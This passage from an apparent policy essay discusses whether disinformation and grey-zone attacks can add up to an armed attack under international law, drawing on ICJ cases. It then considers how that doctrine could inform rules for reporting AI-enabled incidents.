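An armed attack is a grave use of force, so acts that involve no force, such as publishing false articles, seem to add nothing to the total, however many there are. This follows from the structure of the doctrine rather than from any ruling on disinformation, but *Nicaragua* supports it. The court held that merely funding the contras, though an intervention, "does not in itself amount to a use of force", so paying for opinion pieces can hardly be one.

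The port campaign and Dark Clark would therefore not count. A government that wanted to rely on ICCT's count of hybrid incidents would first have to remove those that involved no force, the failed plots that caused no damage and every case with weak attribution. The remaining fires and explosions might still add up to a serious total, but a much smaller one.

The answer is less clear if disinformation leads to violence. In Ducheine's scenario, AI-generated posts stir up anger over the failed payments, and crowds burn shops and public offices. The fires are physical effects, and Ducheine includes indirect effects in the analysis. But the people who set the fires made their own decisions, and some may have been angry before they saw the posts.

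In *Nicaragua*, the judges also relied on a UN declaration that forbids states to instigate civil strife in another country when this involves the threat or use of force. A state that deliberately incited violent riots might therefore be responsible for a use of force. But the judges held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, and it would be odd to treat inciting a crowd as more serious than arming rebels. On this reasoning, the posts would be unlawful but would not bring the victim much closer to a right of self-defence.

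A false message can also cause physical harm by acting directly on a machine or its operator, rather than by changing somebody's opinion. If hackers sent a train driver a false signal and two trains collided, lawyers would judge the operation by the deaths and damage, as they would a cyberattack on the signalling system.

Like trade restrictions, disinformation can be evidence even when it adds nothing to the total. Posts about a power cut ten minutes before it happened would help show that somebody had planned the cut.

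Some proposals would nevertheless bring disinformation within Article 5. Eitvydas Bajarūnas, a Lithuanian ambassador writing for the think tank CEPA, lists cases that might justify a collective response, including disinformation, economic coercion and cyberattacks used at the same time, or an attempt to destabilise a government or manipulate an election. These could be very damaging, and the victim's allies could properly respond with sanctions or technical help. But if the operation involved no force, calling it an armed attack would not make a military response lawful.

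### Declared lines or decisions case by case

Bajarūnas wants NATO to state more clearly what would trigger a collective response, and asks whether cutting all of a member's energy cables would be enough. The concern is that attackers who are unsure of the threshold may assume they can act without consequences. *The West needs to draw the line on Russian, Chinese grey-zone provocations* (2025), published in The Strategist by an Australian think tank, similarly argues that ambiguity has weakened deterrence and encouraged Russia and China to keep testing Western restraint. It would no longer treat acts such as armed incursions into NATO airspace and deliberate interference with undersea cables as ambiguous.

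Experts and diplomats told Euronews that Europe's weak responses were making the Kremlin more willing to take risks (Euronews' *NATO's deterrence increasingly undermined by lack of response to Russian 'hybrid' attacks* (2026)). Declaring a line would not necessarily strengthen those responses. Russia already knows that NATO regards the Leipzig attack as unacceptable. If allies declared a line and then failed to act when Russia crossed it, they could damage deterrence more than by staying vague.

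Attackers can also use a published line, like a numerical reporting threshold, to judge where to stop. The line would be even harder to draw for mixed campaigns, because the allies would have to agree how many fires are as serious as one damaged cable. The attacks also keep changing form. In the Atlantic Council's *NATO allies need a plan for addressing threats below the threshold* (2026), Elisabeth Braw notes that grey-zone aggression can use almost any tool and appear anywhere.

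Braw would leave most of the defence to individual countries, while NATO helps them coordinate and prepare possible responses. She suggests that NATO itself might strike back only in an extremely serious case, such as a coordinated assault on hospitals. Governments also have political reasons to keep their options open. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, insisted in September that no NATO member wanted to escalate (MacDonald (2026), in *‘Nobody wants to escalate’*).

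When governments decide case by case, a gradual campaign may never present an obvious moment for a decision. Each fire is only slightly worse than the last, and 32 governments can always agree to wait for the next one. They could reduce this problem without publishing a threshold by setting fixed dates to review the accumulated attacks, as DORA requires banks to do every month.

Another objection is that accumulation could loosen the limits on war. Self-defence is an exception to the ban on force. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the judges wrote that Article 51 allows it only within "strict confines" and does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond them. Accumulation has no agreed time window, so two neighbours with a long history of border skirmishes might each find enough old incidents to justify an invasion, and the stronger one could choose when to count them.

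The same case suggests a limit on how much force a state may use in response to a series of attacks. The court did not have to rule on proportionality, but it observed that Uganda's capture of airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from its border did not seem proportionate to the cross-border raids. In *Nicaragua*, the court also found the American response unnecessary, partly because it began months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. A state that uses force after adding up two years of small attacks may face the same objection, since it has shown that it could survive them without going to war.

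Rejecting the doctrine entirely would let an attacker kill a few people every week without ever giving the victim a right to defend itself, as long as each raid stayed small. The case for accumulation is therefore strongest when one known attacker carries out a series of armed raids that is likely to continue. The further a campaign is from that, because its methods are mixed, the attacker's identity is uncertain or the gaps between attacks are long, the more weight the objection about loosening the limits on war should carry.

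### What a reporting rule can borrow

A rule on reporting AI incidents could use the doctrine's two main factors for linking attacks, a common purpose and related attackers. The second factor would fill the gap that Gomez and colleagues found in their criteria, which did not cover a shared adversary. A developer could then report that several customers seemed to be working together.

Relying on common purpose as the only link is riskier, because it would also cover sincere opponents of the port lease. A reporting rule could avoid collecting their names by counting common purpose only when there is also evidence of deception or hidden coordination.

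In *Oil Platforms*, the judges repeated a warning from *Nicaragua* that widespread reports of a fact may all come from a single source, in which case they are no stronger as evidence than that source alone. An authority that received the same story from a newspaper, a platform and an AI company would have to check whether all three were relying on the same threat report.

The other lesson is that records made at the time can be evidence of what a party believed. Article 51 requires states to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. In *Nicaragua*, the judges treated the lack of an American report as a sign that the government had not believed it was acting in self-defence. They also noted how late El Salvador had declared itself the victim of an armed attack. A company's short note from January that three customers appeared to be inventing experts would be more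 convincing than a claim in June that it had suspected them all along.

A reporting rule does not need the standard of proof that a state must meet before it uses force. In *Oil Platforms*, the judges found the satellite images of the alleged launch area too unclear and would not rely on an officer's testimony given ten years after the missile strike. They did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, because the United States had to prove that it was Iran. Such a strict standard is right when a wrongly blamed state may be bombed, but it would be excessive for a company's report about suspicious accounts.

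The reporting rule also need not require a particular scale and effects, a request for help from the victim, or the use of force in each act. The port campaign's thirteen acts do not together amount to an armed attack under the law of self-defence, but one report could cover all of them.

That difference creates a risk if officials later use the reports for another purpose. If a file links fires, hacks and fake articles on suspicion, a minister might mistake it for proof of an armed attack. The authority should therefore record how certain each link is and whether each act involved force, so that officials don't treat a long list of propaganda as grounds for war.
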